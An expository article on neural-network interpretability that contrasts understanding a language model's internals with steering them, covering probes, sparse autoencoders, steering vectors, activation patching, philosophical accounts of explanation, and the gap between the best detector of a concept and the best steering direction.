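# Understanding a neural network and steering it: transparency and control as separate goals

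## How researchers read and change a model's internals

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights (also called parameters), which a training procedure adjusts automatically. The people who build a network choose the procedure and the training data. They do not choose the weights, and inspecting the finished weights one by one tells them little about why the network does what it does. Interpretability is the field of research that looks inside trained networks, and researchers come to it with two aims. One is transparency: a true account of what the network computes, good enough to predict its behaviour in cases nobody has tried yet. The other is control: bringing about a chosen behaviour by acting on the network's internals. (Some writers on AI safety also use "control" for security measures around an untrusted system, which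 is a separate subject.)

Most of the evidence on how transparency and control relate comes from language models, and both use the same small set of tools. Formality of tone is a convenient example for all of these tools because it is harmless and easy to recognise, and several groups have run experiments on it.

### From text to activations

A language model takes in text and computes, for every entry in its vocabulary, the probability that this entry comes next. The entries are tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which work in layers. A transformer first looks up a list of numbers for each token of the input, the token's embedding. Each layer then computes an update to that list and adds it on. The update has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so that "bank" after "river" ends up with different numbers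 from "bank" after "savings". The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the list at each position separately. If h is the list at some position as it enters a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step:

m = h + Attention(h and the lists at earlier positions)

h for the next layer = m + MLP(m)

Each layer adds to the list rather than replacing it. After layer 20, the list therefore equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP components in the first twenty layers. This running sum is called the residual stream, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made it the standard way to think about transformers. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the sum into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it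 to the text and starts again.

An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer and one position while processing one input. The model computes new activations for each input, but its weights stay the same. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares editing weights to very precise brain surgery; editing activations changes a component's response only temporarily.

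### Why a concept might be a direction

An activation made of d numbers is a point in a space of d dimensions, and a vector v gives a direction in that space. The linear representation hypothesis is that a concept such as formality corresponds to a direction. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) recounts the best-known early evidence, which came from lists of numbers that represent single words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result near the list for "queen".

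*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, states the hypothesis as two claims. The first is that the dot product v·h (multiply the two lists entry by entry and sum) approximately measures how strongly the concept is present in h. The second is that adding a multiple of v to h shifts the model's behaviour accordingly. Because the hypothesis covers both reading and changing a model's internals, it is easy to test one claim and assume the other.

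Researchers look for concepts in directions rather than single coordinates because no operation in the residual stream treats any one coordinate specially, so there is no reason to expect a concept to line up with one. Individual neurons inside the MLPs also often respond to several unrelated concepts. The evidence favours a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts are directions, over a strong version, that all of them are. Barez and colleagues list several counterexamples, including concepts that fit a curved surface better than a line, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

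### Reading formality

Start with sentences that say roughly the same thing in two tones. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, used pairs such as "Are you posing a rhetorical question?" and "Sounds like a rhetorical question :)". Run the model on many of each, record the activation at one chosen layer and position, and average each group. The difference-in-means vector is

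v = average informal activation − average formal activation.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that with matched pairs, this equals the average of the individual differences. So v is the average change from a formal sentence to its informal version.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with a formal average of (1, 2) and an informal average of (4, 6). Subtracting the formal average from the informal one gives v = (3, 4), which can be used to classify sentences. The formal average scores v·h = 11 and the informal average scores 36, so the midpoint, 23.5, is the natural dividing line. A new sentence with activation (3, 5) scores 29 and counts as informal.

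A probe is a classifier that a researcher trains for the purpose. The simplest kind computes

probability of "informal" = σ(w·h + b),

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training finds the w and b that make the fewest or mildest errors on labelled examples. The direction w need not equal v, since the means alone fix v while w can tilt to exploit anything that helps separate the two groups. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information from which one can work out the label. It leaves open whether the model uses that information, and even whether the information concerns formality at all. In the pair above, the informal sentence ends in a smiley, and a probe trained on such pairs could do well as a smiley detector.

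Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, guarded against this by using the same word in both classes: "fire" in a sentence about a fire in London, and "fire" in "That movie was straight fire." They also used the third reading tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second, smaller network, which a researcher trains to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

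h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …, with nearly all the z's equal to zero.

Training rewards the SAE for reconstructing h accurately and penalises it for using many entries. Each entry is a feature; z measures how active it is and d is its direction. Nobody specifies the features in advance, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one responds to. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted many interpretable features this way from a one-layer transformer. Kialy and colleagues took a ready-made SAE with 131,072 features for Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT and ranked every feature by how much more often it was active on slang uses of a word than on literal ones. At layer 20, 97% of one feature's activations were on slang, but it fired on only 24% of the slang uses. Ten features ranked in the top hundred in English, Hebrew and Russian, compared with an average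 of fewer than one when the labels were shuffled. The researchers interpreted these ten as a shared core of informality.

### Changing formality

Steering means altering activations while the model runs, most simply by adding a vector:

h′ = h + αv.

h is the original activation at the chosen layer, h′ is what the later layers receive instead, and the number α sets the strength and sign of the push. With v as defined above, a positive α pushes towards informal text and a negative α towards formal text. Setting α = 0 leaves the model unmodified, and *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses this as a control.

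The strength of an intervention depends on the length of v as well as on α, so a larger α does not by itself mean a stronger intervention. If v is the raw difference of means, α = 1 is one typical step from formal to informal, which in the toy example moves (1, 2) exactly to (4, 6). Scalena and colleagues used this scale and tried values from −1 to 4. Kialy and colleagues averaged the directions of their ten features, shrank the result to length 1, and tried values from −150 to 100.

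Their steering worked, within limits. Given the opening "Yo, that party was", the model continued with "a lot of fun. I met some interesting people" when steered towards formality and "LIT last night!" when steered the other way. Across six languages that had not been used to find the features, average formality on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.548 at the most formal setting to 0.245 at the most informal. Another language model assigned these scores, which correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.62). About one completion in ten switched out of the requested language, usually into English. Beyond α = 100, perplexity rose sharply. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and researchers use it as a rough gauge of fluency. Scalena and colleagues, who steered the Mistral 7B model with a different vector for each token it generated, found that even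 weak constant steering of formality raised perplexity. They also found that applying a vector for formal tone with α = −1 made the text less formal than the model's default. Applying the vector for informal tone in the same way did not make the text more formal, presumably because the model was hardly informal to begin with.

A researcher can also delete the component of an activation that lies along v:

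h′ = h − (v·h / v·v) v.

After deletion, v·h′ is zero for every sentence, so this readout no longer separates formal from informal sentences. Researchers usually delete a component to find out whether the model depends on it. A score of zero does not necessarily mean a neutral tone. In the toy example, the formal average is 11, so deletion moves every sentence to a point beyond the formal average. A researcher who wants neutrality has to measure from the overall average instead.

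Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another, so it doesn't require computing a vector first. The researcher runs the model on one input, stores an activation, then runs the model on a second input and overwrites the activation at the same place with the stored one. To study formality, a researcher could copy an activation from a polite request into the run on a casual version of it and see whether the reply becomes polite. This also copies everything else in the activation, including the topic, so the two inputs should differ only in the property being studied.

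Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did this with true and false statements. Their prompt ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and a second version replaced Chicago with Toronto, which makes the statement true. They stored the activations from the Toronto run, swapped them into the Chicago run one position and layer at a time, and recorded how far the answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE. In LLaMA-2-13B, the swap mattered at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the last position, where the model is about to answer. Finding such places is called localisation. Marks and Tegmark guessed that the activations at the end of the statement held a summary of whether it was true, and went on to study those.

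The last tool changes the model's weights, so it affects every later run. Some MLPs finish by adding a fixed list of numbers, b, to their output. Replacing b with b + αv makes the model add αv at every position of every input, which builds the steering formula into the model. Researchers more often edit weights to change facts than tone. According to Barez and colleagues, they usually first locate the MLP blocks that most affect the model's recall of a fact and then alter the matrices in those blocks.

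### One vector, two uses

The same v has now served as a readout, a number that measures a property, and as a lever, a means of changing behaviour. Putting the two formulas together gives

v·h′ = v·h + α(v·v).

Adding v to an activation raises the readout along v by a fixed amount, even if v is a random vector. So if a formality score is computed from the steered activation, a higher score doesn't show that steering made the model's writing more formal. Researchers need to check the text the model writes, and whether a similar random vector would have changed it in the same way. Kialy and colleagues ran that comparison with random features and found that the shift in tone was specific to their ten features.

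Marks and Tegmark tested whether a single vector could both classify statements as true or false and change a model's answers. They computed the difference between the model's mean activations on true and false statements about which country a city is in, including statements with "not". Such a vector could also classify statements on other subjects, especially in the larger models. They then added it to the activations at the end of false statements about the meanings of Spanish words, and subtracted it for true ones. On their scale, 0 means the model's answers did not change, and 1 means it labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones, or the reverse. LLaMA-2-13B scored 0.85 from false to true and 0.97 from true to false, though other vectors that classified about equally well changed the answers far less.

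### Representation engineering

The habit of treating reading and changing a model's internals as one project comes from *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), whose subtitle is "A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency." They contrasted their approach with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network from the bottom up, in terms of neurons and the circuits that connect them. Borrowing from a school of cognitive neuroscience, they proposed studying patterns of activity across whole populations of neurons, and they divided the work into representation reading and representation control.

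To read a concept, they prompted the model about it ("Consider the amount of…"), recorded activations for a set of examples, took differences between pairs, and extracted the direction along which those differences varied most. The readout is the dot product of an activation with this "reading vector". On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the largest LLaMA-2 chat model scored 29.9% by the standard test, which takes the answer the model rates most probable. Choosing answers by the readout instead gave between 65.9% and 69.8%. For control, they added the reading vector, subtracted it or projected it out. Vectors computed separately for each input worked considerably better. Steering models towards honesty raised accuracy on the same questions by 18.1 percentage points over the ordinary result.

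Zou and colleagues wrote that prediction from activations shows only correlation. Stimulating or suppressing the activity tests whether it has a causal effect, removing it tests whether it is necessary, and removing and then restoring it tests whether it is sufficient. They also warned that a method that works for reading may not work for control. But they argued that a reading method that does yield effective control deserves more trust, because the evidence is causal. They called the whole programme, including control, transparency.

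Two years later, Bartoszcze and colleagues presented reading and control as two steps of a single procedure, with the second using the knowledge gained in the first. Barez and colleagues accept steering as evidence that a direction influences behaviour, but they deny that it establishes transparency by itself. The added vector may affect several features at once, or produce the desired behaviour by a route the model does not normally take. For example, adding the informality vector and getting "LIT last night!" shows that the vector changed the model's tone, but does not by itself show how the model normally produces an informal tone.

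## What transparency claims and what control claims

Transparency and control have different criteria for success, and a result can meet one set without meeting the other. Whether the informality vector that produced "LIT last night!" counts as a success therefore depends on which goal the researcher had.

Control succeeds when an intervention on the model's internals produces the chosen behaviour over a stated range and with acceptable side effects. The range has to be stated because, as Barez and colleagues warn, a direction found for one model, task or set of texts may not work for another. Kialy and colleagues make a good control claim because they measured the intervention's limits, including how often the steered text slipped into another language. The intervention would fail for someone who needs every reply in the user's own language. The claim includes no explanation of why the vector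 works, and the vector would still shift tone in the same way if the researchers' interpretation of the ten features were wrong.

Transparency succeeds when an account of the model's computation is true and can predict cases nobody has tried. A successful intervention doesn't guarantee that the account behind it meets this standard. People used to drain marshes to get rid of the bad air they blamed for malaria. This often worked because mosquitoes breed in marshes, even though the explanation was false. Sleeping beside a marsh under a net would expose the mistake, because a net keeps out mosquitoes but lets in the air.

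### Explanation as the answer to "what if"

The philosopher James Woodward defines explanation in terms of control. Under his theory, interventionism, a relationship explains something if people could in principle use it to manipulate that thing (Woodward 2000). The manipulation does not have to be feasible, as long as the relationship correctly describes what would happen if somebody carried it out.

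According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, one quantity, C, causes another, E, if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probabilities of its values. An intervention is an experimental change to C that affects E, if at all, only through C. An explanation combines a causal generalisation, E = f(C), with the actual value of C. Together they show what E is and what it would have been had C been different. Woodward calls questions about the latter "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. Coulomb's law explains the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire in this sense because it also gives the field for a wire bent into a loop. The wire's colour is not part of the explanation because repainting the wire would not change the field.

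Some generalisations hold over a wider range of interventions than others. Hooke's law, F = −kX, gives the force with which a spring resists an extension X, and it fails once someone stretches the spring too far. Newton's law of gravitation survives much larger changes, though it too fails in the end. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, make this range the main measure of how deep an explanation goes. Their humblest example is a rule that a gardener might use:

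Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U.

Y is the height of a particular plant, X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of water and fertiliser it gets, a₁ and a₂ are constants, and U stands for unknown sources of error. The rule gives about the right change in height for modest changes in water or fertiliser, so it explains something. It gives the wrong answer if the gardener pours on a lot of water on the last day of the season. We would expect a theory of the plant's physiology to hold in that case too, and it would explain more.

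With a steering result such as "adding αv at layer 20 shifts the tone by about this much," a researcher can correctly answer one question, namely what would have happened to the tone if someone had added v, as long as α isn't too large. An account of how the model arrives at a tone would also have to cover many other cases, such as what would have happened if the user had been rude, if a researcher had deleted the output of the attention component in layer 12, or if the prompt had asked for a formal letter that quotes slang. On the interventionist view, then, control and understanding differ in how many of these questions they let a researcher answer, and a researcher whose vector works can already answer at least one.

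Hitchcock and Woodward measure an explanation's range by how many other possible states of the same system it covers, not by how many systems it covers. A recipe for steering vectors that works on twenty models is useful, but its success on the other nineteen does not deepen the explanation of any one of them. Hitchcock and Woodward also point out that a deeper explanation can be less accurate. A deep theory of plant growth may predict a plant's height less accurately than a simple rule does within the rule's own domain. The same could easily happen in a network. Someone who only wants informal text may do better with a crude vector and a measured curve of its effects than with a half-finished theory of tone.

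One of their complications applies directly to steering. Watering the plant with a high-pressure hose doesn't count as an intervention on the amount of water, because the jet also damages the plant, which affects its height. Similarly, adding v to an activation is a clean intervention on the activation, but it is much less certain to be a clean intervention on the model's politeness, since v may alter other things that also affect how polite the text sounds.

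### Manipulation, or parts and their organisation

Some philosophers, including Ian Hacking in *Representing and Intervening* (1983), put more weight on manipulation than this. According to the London Review of Books' review of the book, a friend told Hacking about an experiment in which the experimenter adjusted the charge on a tiny niobium ball by spraying it with positrons or electrons. Hacking concluded, in the book's best-known line, "If you can spray them, then they are real." He argued that electrons stop being hypothetical once people can systematically use them to manipulate other parts of nature.

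The argument shows that electrons exist, but not that the physicists' theory of them is right. It also doesn't apply well to steering. The experimenter could spray electrons only because they existed, but a researcher can add any vector to an activation, even a random one. Being able to add v therefore doesn't show that v played any part in the model beforehand.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, gives a better argument for manipulation. If a feature really causes a behaviour, changing the feature should change the behaviour in a predictable way, so steering tests whether an explanation has found a mechanism or only a correlation. If an account implies that subtracting v will make the model curt, and the model stays polite, the account needs revising. A passed test is less informative than a failed one, because rival accounts may imply the same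 result. The review also warns that steering may suppress the visible symptoms without changing the underlying computation.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) includes control in its definition of understanding. It defines understanding how a network makes decisions as being able to use knowledge of the network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour "or to accomplish other practical goals", one of which is more precise control. Steering with a difference-in-means vector wouldn't qualify as understanding, since computing the vector takes no knowledge of mechanisms. But because of the "or", a researcher who knows one part of a mechanism and edits it successfully does qualify, even if they can't predict what the model will do with the next prompt. Treating transparency and control as separate goals means removing that alternative from the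 definition and requiring prediction.

The "new mechanists" in the philosophy of biology hold that explaining a phenomenon means describing the parts that produce it, how they interact and how they are organised. On this view, correct answers about inputs and outputs, however many, do not amount to understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a randomised trial can support the claim that a drug causes recovery without revealing how the drug works. Some mechanists demand very detailed explanations. Carl Craver calls even the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse a "mechanism sketch", because it gave a role to channels opening and closing in the cell membrane but did not specify the molecular machinery that opens and closes them. Critics reply that leaving out detail sometimes improves an explanation.

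Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, apply the mechanists' standard to neural networks because nobody can test every possible input. They want an account of how a network's parts work together, so that people can predict how it will handle inputs they haven't tested. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. People could not have foreseen this error through ordinary reliability testing, and highlighting the label as the influential part of the image didn't explain it. Researchers then looked inside the model and found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the error easy to explain and predict.

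If we measure an explanation's depth by the number of what-if questions it answers, the most detailed description always counts as the deepest. Franklin-Hall (2016) raises this objection to Woodward's theory in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*. For example, anyone with the full list of a neural network's weights can answer any what-if question about its computation by changing an input or an activation, running the model and looking at the result. Everyone who downloads an open model has that list, but nobody understands the model just by having it. Millière and Buckner make a similar point in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. They consider a complete mathematical description of a language model as one giant composite function useless for explaining what the model does in specific contexts.

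The definition of transparency must therefore require that the predictions come from an account a person can reason with, not from running the model to see what happens. This is also the best argument for describing the network's parts and organisation, which is the usual way to turn millions of numbers into something a person can think about.

### Three rungs of evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should state interpretability claims in the language of causal inference. They start from computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder", which sorts causal questions into three rungs by the evidence needed to answer them. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. Their running example is refusal, when a chat model declines to do what a prompt asks.

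The bottom rung is association, which concerns whether certain activations go together with refusal. They do if p(y | h) ≠ p(y), meaning that knowing the activation h changes the probability of the outcome y. A good probe on a layer shows this, which supports the claim that one can decode refusal from that layer. It does not support the claim that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both h and the refusal.

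On the middle rung, intervention, the researcher compares p(y) with p(y | do(h := h̃)). The "do" means the researcher sets the activation to h̃ and lets the rest of the computation run. Steering, patching and deletion are all interventions. If the refusal rate changes, intervening on this activation affects refusal under the tested conditions. The result doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold up against a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the model's refusals).

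The top rung is the counterfactual, which concerns one particular run. For example, given that the model complied with this harmful prompt, what change to its activations would have made it refuse? To answer such a question, Pearl infers the unobserved background factors from what happened, changes the variable of interest, and recomputes the outcome with the background factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching performs only the second step, and that most "counterfactual" claims in interpretability are therefore claims about interventions.

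That seems too strict for raw activations. Given the same prompt, weights and random seed, a model's run is repeatable apart from rounding errors, so a researcher can change one activation, run the model again and see what would have happened. The difficulty is real for questions about concepts, and claims to have understood a model are mostly about concepts. "Would the model have refused if it had taken the request to be harmful?" has no answer until someone specifies which activations amount to taking a request to be harmful, and what else stays the same when those activations change.

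Several answers may still fit the evidence even when it comes from the right rung. Joshi and colleagues define an estimand as the quantity that would answer the question if computed exactly, and an equivalence class as a set of hypotheses that cannot be told apart with the available interactions. They give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them or picking them up will not distinguish them, but using a magnet will. The evidence determines an estimand only if every hypothesis left in the class gives it the same value. A claim can therefore go beyond its evidence either because it belongs to a higher rung or because it asserts one hypothesis when the class still contains several.

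Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 papers and compared the rung each method can support with the rung the wording suggests. They counted "the model encodes X", for instance, as a top-rung claim. In 53.5% of cases, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supports. This figure is uncertain, partly because a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the initial judgements. When seven models repeated the classification, their agreement on the size of the gap was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The share also falls to 47% if phrases such as "the circuit" are treated as convention. Joshi and colleagues stress that the result concerns vocabulary and is not evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable.

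### From "more polite" to "a politeness variable"

Joshi and colleagues consider a steering vector v that reliably makes a model's text more polite. The researcher adds αv to the activations h at some layer and finds that politeness varies with α. The estimand is p(y | do(h := h + αv)) as a function of α, which the experiment measures directly. The result supports the claim that v can be used to control politeness for the prompts and strengths tested.

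People often go on to say that the model "has a politeness variable" or "represents politeness". This implies that even when nobody is steering the model, it computes a quantity corresponding to politeness, that later parts of the model use this quantity, and that the quantity varies along the direction v.

The researcher's curve, in which the text gets more polite as α rises, fits several hypotheses besides a politeness variable. The model might have no such variable, only one tendency to hedge and another to use titles and full sentences, and v adds a little of each. Or v might be one of many vectors with the same effect, and nothing in the model singles it out. Or v might push the later layers into a state that ordinary text never produces, and that state causes the polite wording. These hypotheses belong to the same equivalence class as the politeness variable, so measuring the curve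 more finely would not separate them.

Even the vector's name depends on the examples used to derive it. If the polite sentences in the data were also the formal ones, "formality" would fit v just as well. To tell the two apart, researchers need sentences that are polite but casual ("you're a star, thanks!") and others that are formal but rude ("I found your letter as tedious as its author").

For the stronger claim, Joshi and colleagues ask for evidence that v works on texts unlike those it came from and that its effect is specific. Ideally, interventions on v should also combine with the rest of the computation as a causal description of the model implies. For politeness, this might mean that writing to a judge and following an instruction to be courteous both raise the same variable, and that lowering it in either case makes the reply curt.

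Millière and Buckner add that, on mainstream philosophical theories, an activation pattern represents a property only if it carries information about the property, influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and can misrepresent the property. A model that represents a user's politeness should sometimes misjudge it, for example by taking a sarcastic "how very kind of you" at face value and replying accordingly. A steering curve is evidence that the pattern influences behaviour, but not that it can misrepresent the property.

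Control requires less than transparency. Joshi and colleagues suggest that identifying a subspace, a set of directions that together cover a group of related concepts, may be enough for steering, whereas editing a piece of knowledge requires picking out the individual elements. A vector that mixes politeness with deference may work well for making a customer-service bot more polite, but it would be a poor basis for saying what the model represents.

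### Four cases

The drug with a successful trial and an unknown mechanism is a case of control without understanding, and so is the informality vector.

Understanding without control is common in science. Hitchcock and Woodward count Newton's explanation of the tides as a deep one, although nobody can move the Moon to change them. Woodward's account allows for such cases because it requires only that an intervention be possible in principle. A researcher can set every number in a neural network, but may still understand an error without being able to fix it, if the fix must not do unacceptable damage to the network's other abilities. The neurons that respond to both images and text explain why CLIP mistakes a labelled apple for a phone, and knowing about them helps people predict similar errors, but it doesn't provide a fix. A fix would have to stop the label from overriding the apple while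 leaving CLIP able to use writing where it matters, such as on a street sign. If the same neurons serve both purposes, that also explains why the error is hard to fix.

The clearest case of both transparency and control comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which Chris Olah and colleagues studied neurons that respond to curves. As Kästner and Crook recount, the researchers traced the neurons' connections back through the early layers to the input, a circuit of about 50,000 parameters. They found that the circuit combines simple edge filters into lines and lines into curves, an algorithm that can be described in a few sentences. They also showed the neurons artificial curves with different fills and colours, which ruled out the possibility that the neurons detect particular curved objects. One of the researchers then built a curve detector by hand, setting its weights according to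 this account, and it responded to the same images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, and a badly wrong account probably would not have passed it. However, the work covers only one visual feature, and it demonstrates control over a reconstruction of the circuit rather than over the whole model's behaviour.

A probe can be highly accurate without providing transparency or control. Joshi and colleagues give the example of BERT, an older language model. A simple probe can read parts of speech from BERT's activations with over 97% accuracy. But probes of similar capacity can also learn random labels with no linguistic content, and removing the information that the part-of-speech probes used had little effect on BERT's ability to predict words. Millière and Buckner compare this kind of decoding to throwing block letters into a pond and reading the ripples.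 Someone with good enough equipment could work out the word, even though the pond does not represent it.

An accurate probe that fails to steer is not a clear case of understanding without control, because decoding a property is the weakest kind of transparency result. *Representation Without Control* (2026) notes that a readable direction may have no causal connection to the model's outputs. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and Park (2026) attribute the expectation that such a probe should steer to an unstated assumption that the direction that best detects a behaviour is the same as, or close to, the one that controls it.

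## Detecting a concept and steering by it

The best detector of a behaviour is often not the best means of steering it. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) called this mismatch the predict/control discrepancy in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*. A plainer name is the detection–steering gap. Several groups had already encountered it, including Marks and Tegmark with their vectors for truth.

Part of the gap between detecting a concept and steering by it is statistical. A good readout has to filter out everything except the concept, so its direction can be far from the one in which the concept moves the activations. The gap can also arise because a model computes a property but doesn't use it for the behaviour the researcher wants to change, in which case a better readout won't help.

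### A readout that cancels noise

Suppose an activation has only two numbers:

x₁ = s + n

x₂ = 0.1n

Here s is the concept, say 0 for a formal sentence and 1 for an informal one. The noise, n, is everything else that varies between sentences, such as topic and length. Assume that n is independent of s and follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Making a sentence informal adds 1 to x₁ and leaves x₂ alone, so the concept moves activations in the direction (1, 0). This is also the difference-in-means vector, because the noise averages out. It makes a poor readout, though. x₁ mixes the concept with the noise, and the best possible cut-off on x₁ sorts only about 69% of sentences correctly. A probe can do better by using x₂, which holds a faint copy of the noise:

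x₁ − 10x₂ = s + n − n = s.

This readout is right every time. Its direction, (1, −10), is almost perpendicular to the concept's own direction, (1, 0). The cosine of the angle between them is 1/√101, or about 0.1, so the angle is about 84°. The readout puts most of its weight on the second number, which carries no information about the concept.

Now suppose a researcher steers with (1, −10). To raise the readout by 1, the researcher adds 1/101 of that vector, roughly (0.01, −0.1). The result is the activation the model would have computed for a sentence with s higher by 1 and n lower by 0.99. The readout rises by the intended amount, but the push has changed the topic or the length about as much as the tone. Adding (1, 0) also raises s by 1 but leaves n unchanged.

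How much each push changes the model's behaviour depends on what the later layers do with the two numbers. If they use only x₁, adding (0.01, −0.1) has almost no effect. If they compute x₁ − 10x₂, (1, −10) is the most efficient push for its length, but it also disturbs whatever else depends on n. We can't tell from the probe which is the case, because its training uses only activations and labels, not the later layers.

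### Filters and patterns

Brain researchers ran into the same problem earlier. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second recording from the first, so it gives both sensors weights of equal size. Anyone who took a large weight as a sign of the brain signal would wrongly conclude that the second sensor records it too.

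Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish between a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the data, and a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal shows up in each channel. A filter's weights differ from the pattern because they have to suppress everything else as well as amplify the signal. Someone building a brain–computer interface for a paralysed patient only needs a filter that works, while a surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern.

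For a single readout w, the conversion is

pattern ∝ Σw,

where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each pair of numbers varies together. If half the sentences in the two-number example are informal, x₁ has a variance of 1.25, x₂ has a variance of 0.01, and their covariance is 0.1. Then

Σw = (1.25 − 10 × 0.1, 0.1 − 10 × 0.01) = (0.25, 0),

which points along (1, 0), as it should. Filter and pattern coincide if the channels are uncorrelated and equally variable, but Haufe and colleagues note that real brain data are hardly ever uncorrelated. Neuroscientists still use the conversion for this reason, for instance in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, a 2026 study of magnetic recordings from the brain.

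The pattern is the better starting point for steering because it is the change in activations that normally accompanies the concept. But this is only a correlation, and the later layers may not respond to the pattern.

The heartbeat example is the two-number example with x₂ = n instead of 0.1n. This change makes the perfect readout (1, −1) and reduces the angle from 84° to 45°, although the two numbers carry the same information as before. The size of the angle therefore depends partly on the scale at which a network stores values.

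### Between the probe and the difference in means

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, tested the statistical explanation on three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a whole family of directions from the difference-in-means vector Δμ:

w ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ.

Σ_W is the covariance within each class, I is the identity matrix, and λ controls how much the covariance affects the direction. When λ is small, the formula uses the covariance to cancel noise and gives a direction like (1, −10). As λ grows, the covariance matters less and the direction approaches that of Δμ, like (1, 0).

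They tested each direction as both a probe and a steering vector, for truthfulness (using TruthfulQA) and sentiment (using 2,000 Yelp reviews). Stronger steering usually has a larger effect, so they adjusted the strengths until every direction changed the model's predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences by the same amount. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe was not the best steering direction, and steering worked better with directions closer to Δμ. When they repeated the comparison at ten depths, the same held in 59 of 60 cases.

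For sentiment, a direction partway along the dial steered 27–56% more strongly than Δμ, though this advantage shrank or vanished when the probing and steering texts matched. Sadeghi and Becker also used a linear map to transfer directions from one model to another. The probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance. Steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect than the probes did in 11 of 12 model pairs, although nine of the pairs were inconclusive by the criteria set beforehand.

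Probe directions can still be useful for steering. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tried to change which of two conflicting instructions Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed, such as a request for JSON and a request for plain text. The direction that separated the cases best scored only 0.156 for steering success and made the model refuse and repeat itself. An average of the probes for the separate conflicts scored 0.530. Perhaps averaging cancelled what was specific to each conflict and kept what they shared.

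### One concept, several vectors

Wattenberg and Viégas accept that probes pick up irrelevant correlations, but they suggest that something else may widen the gap. If a network represented a scene just by adding up the vectors for its contents, a duck sitting on a capybara would look the same as a capybara sitting on a duck. To keep them apart, the network could pass one of the two items, y, through a matrix A before adding it to the other, x:

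r = x + Ay.

A concept with the vector v then appears as v when it belongs to x and as Av when it belongs to y. If A is something like a random rotation, v and Av are nearly perpendicular, and a sparse autoencoder would represent them as separate features. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features.

Their example is a layer that adds information about the previous word to the activation for the current one. After this layer, v means that the current word is toxic, and Av means that the previous word was. Suppose a researcher trains a probe at the last word of each prompt, which is usually a harmless word like "the". The probe would learn Av and might predict toxic continuations well. But if the model's next word depends mainly on whether the current word is toxic, subtracting Av will do little. The best intervention would subtract some mixture of v and Av, and the researcher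 would have to find the right proportions by experiment.

Both vectors here represent the concept, unlike the noise in the two-number example. Wattenberg and Viégas describe the analysis as speculative, and they did not test it on a trained model.

### Questions about places that don't exist

Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2-2B-it, a small Google model, 50 questions about invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 about real ones. The model made up answers to about 70% of questions about invented things. Yet from layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen example from one group scores higher than one from the other, so 0.5 is chance.)

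The difference-in-means vector also separated the groups perfectly, but adding it to induce refusals made the model refuse less and fabricate more. A sparse autoencoder feature was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones. Amplifying it up to fifty times produced no additional refusals.

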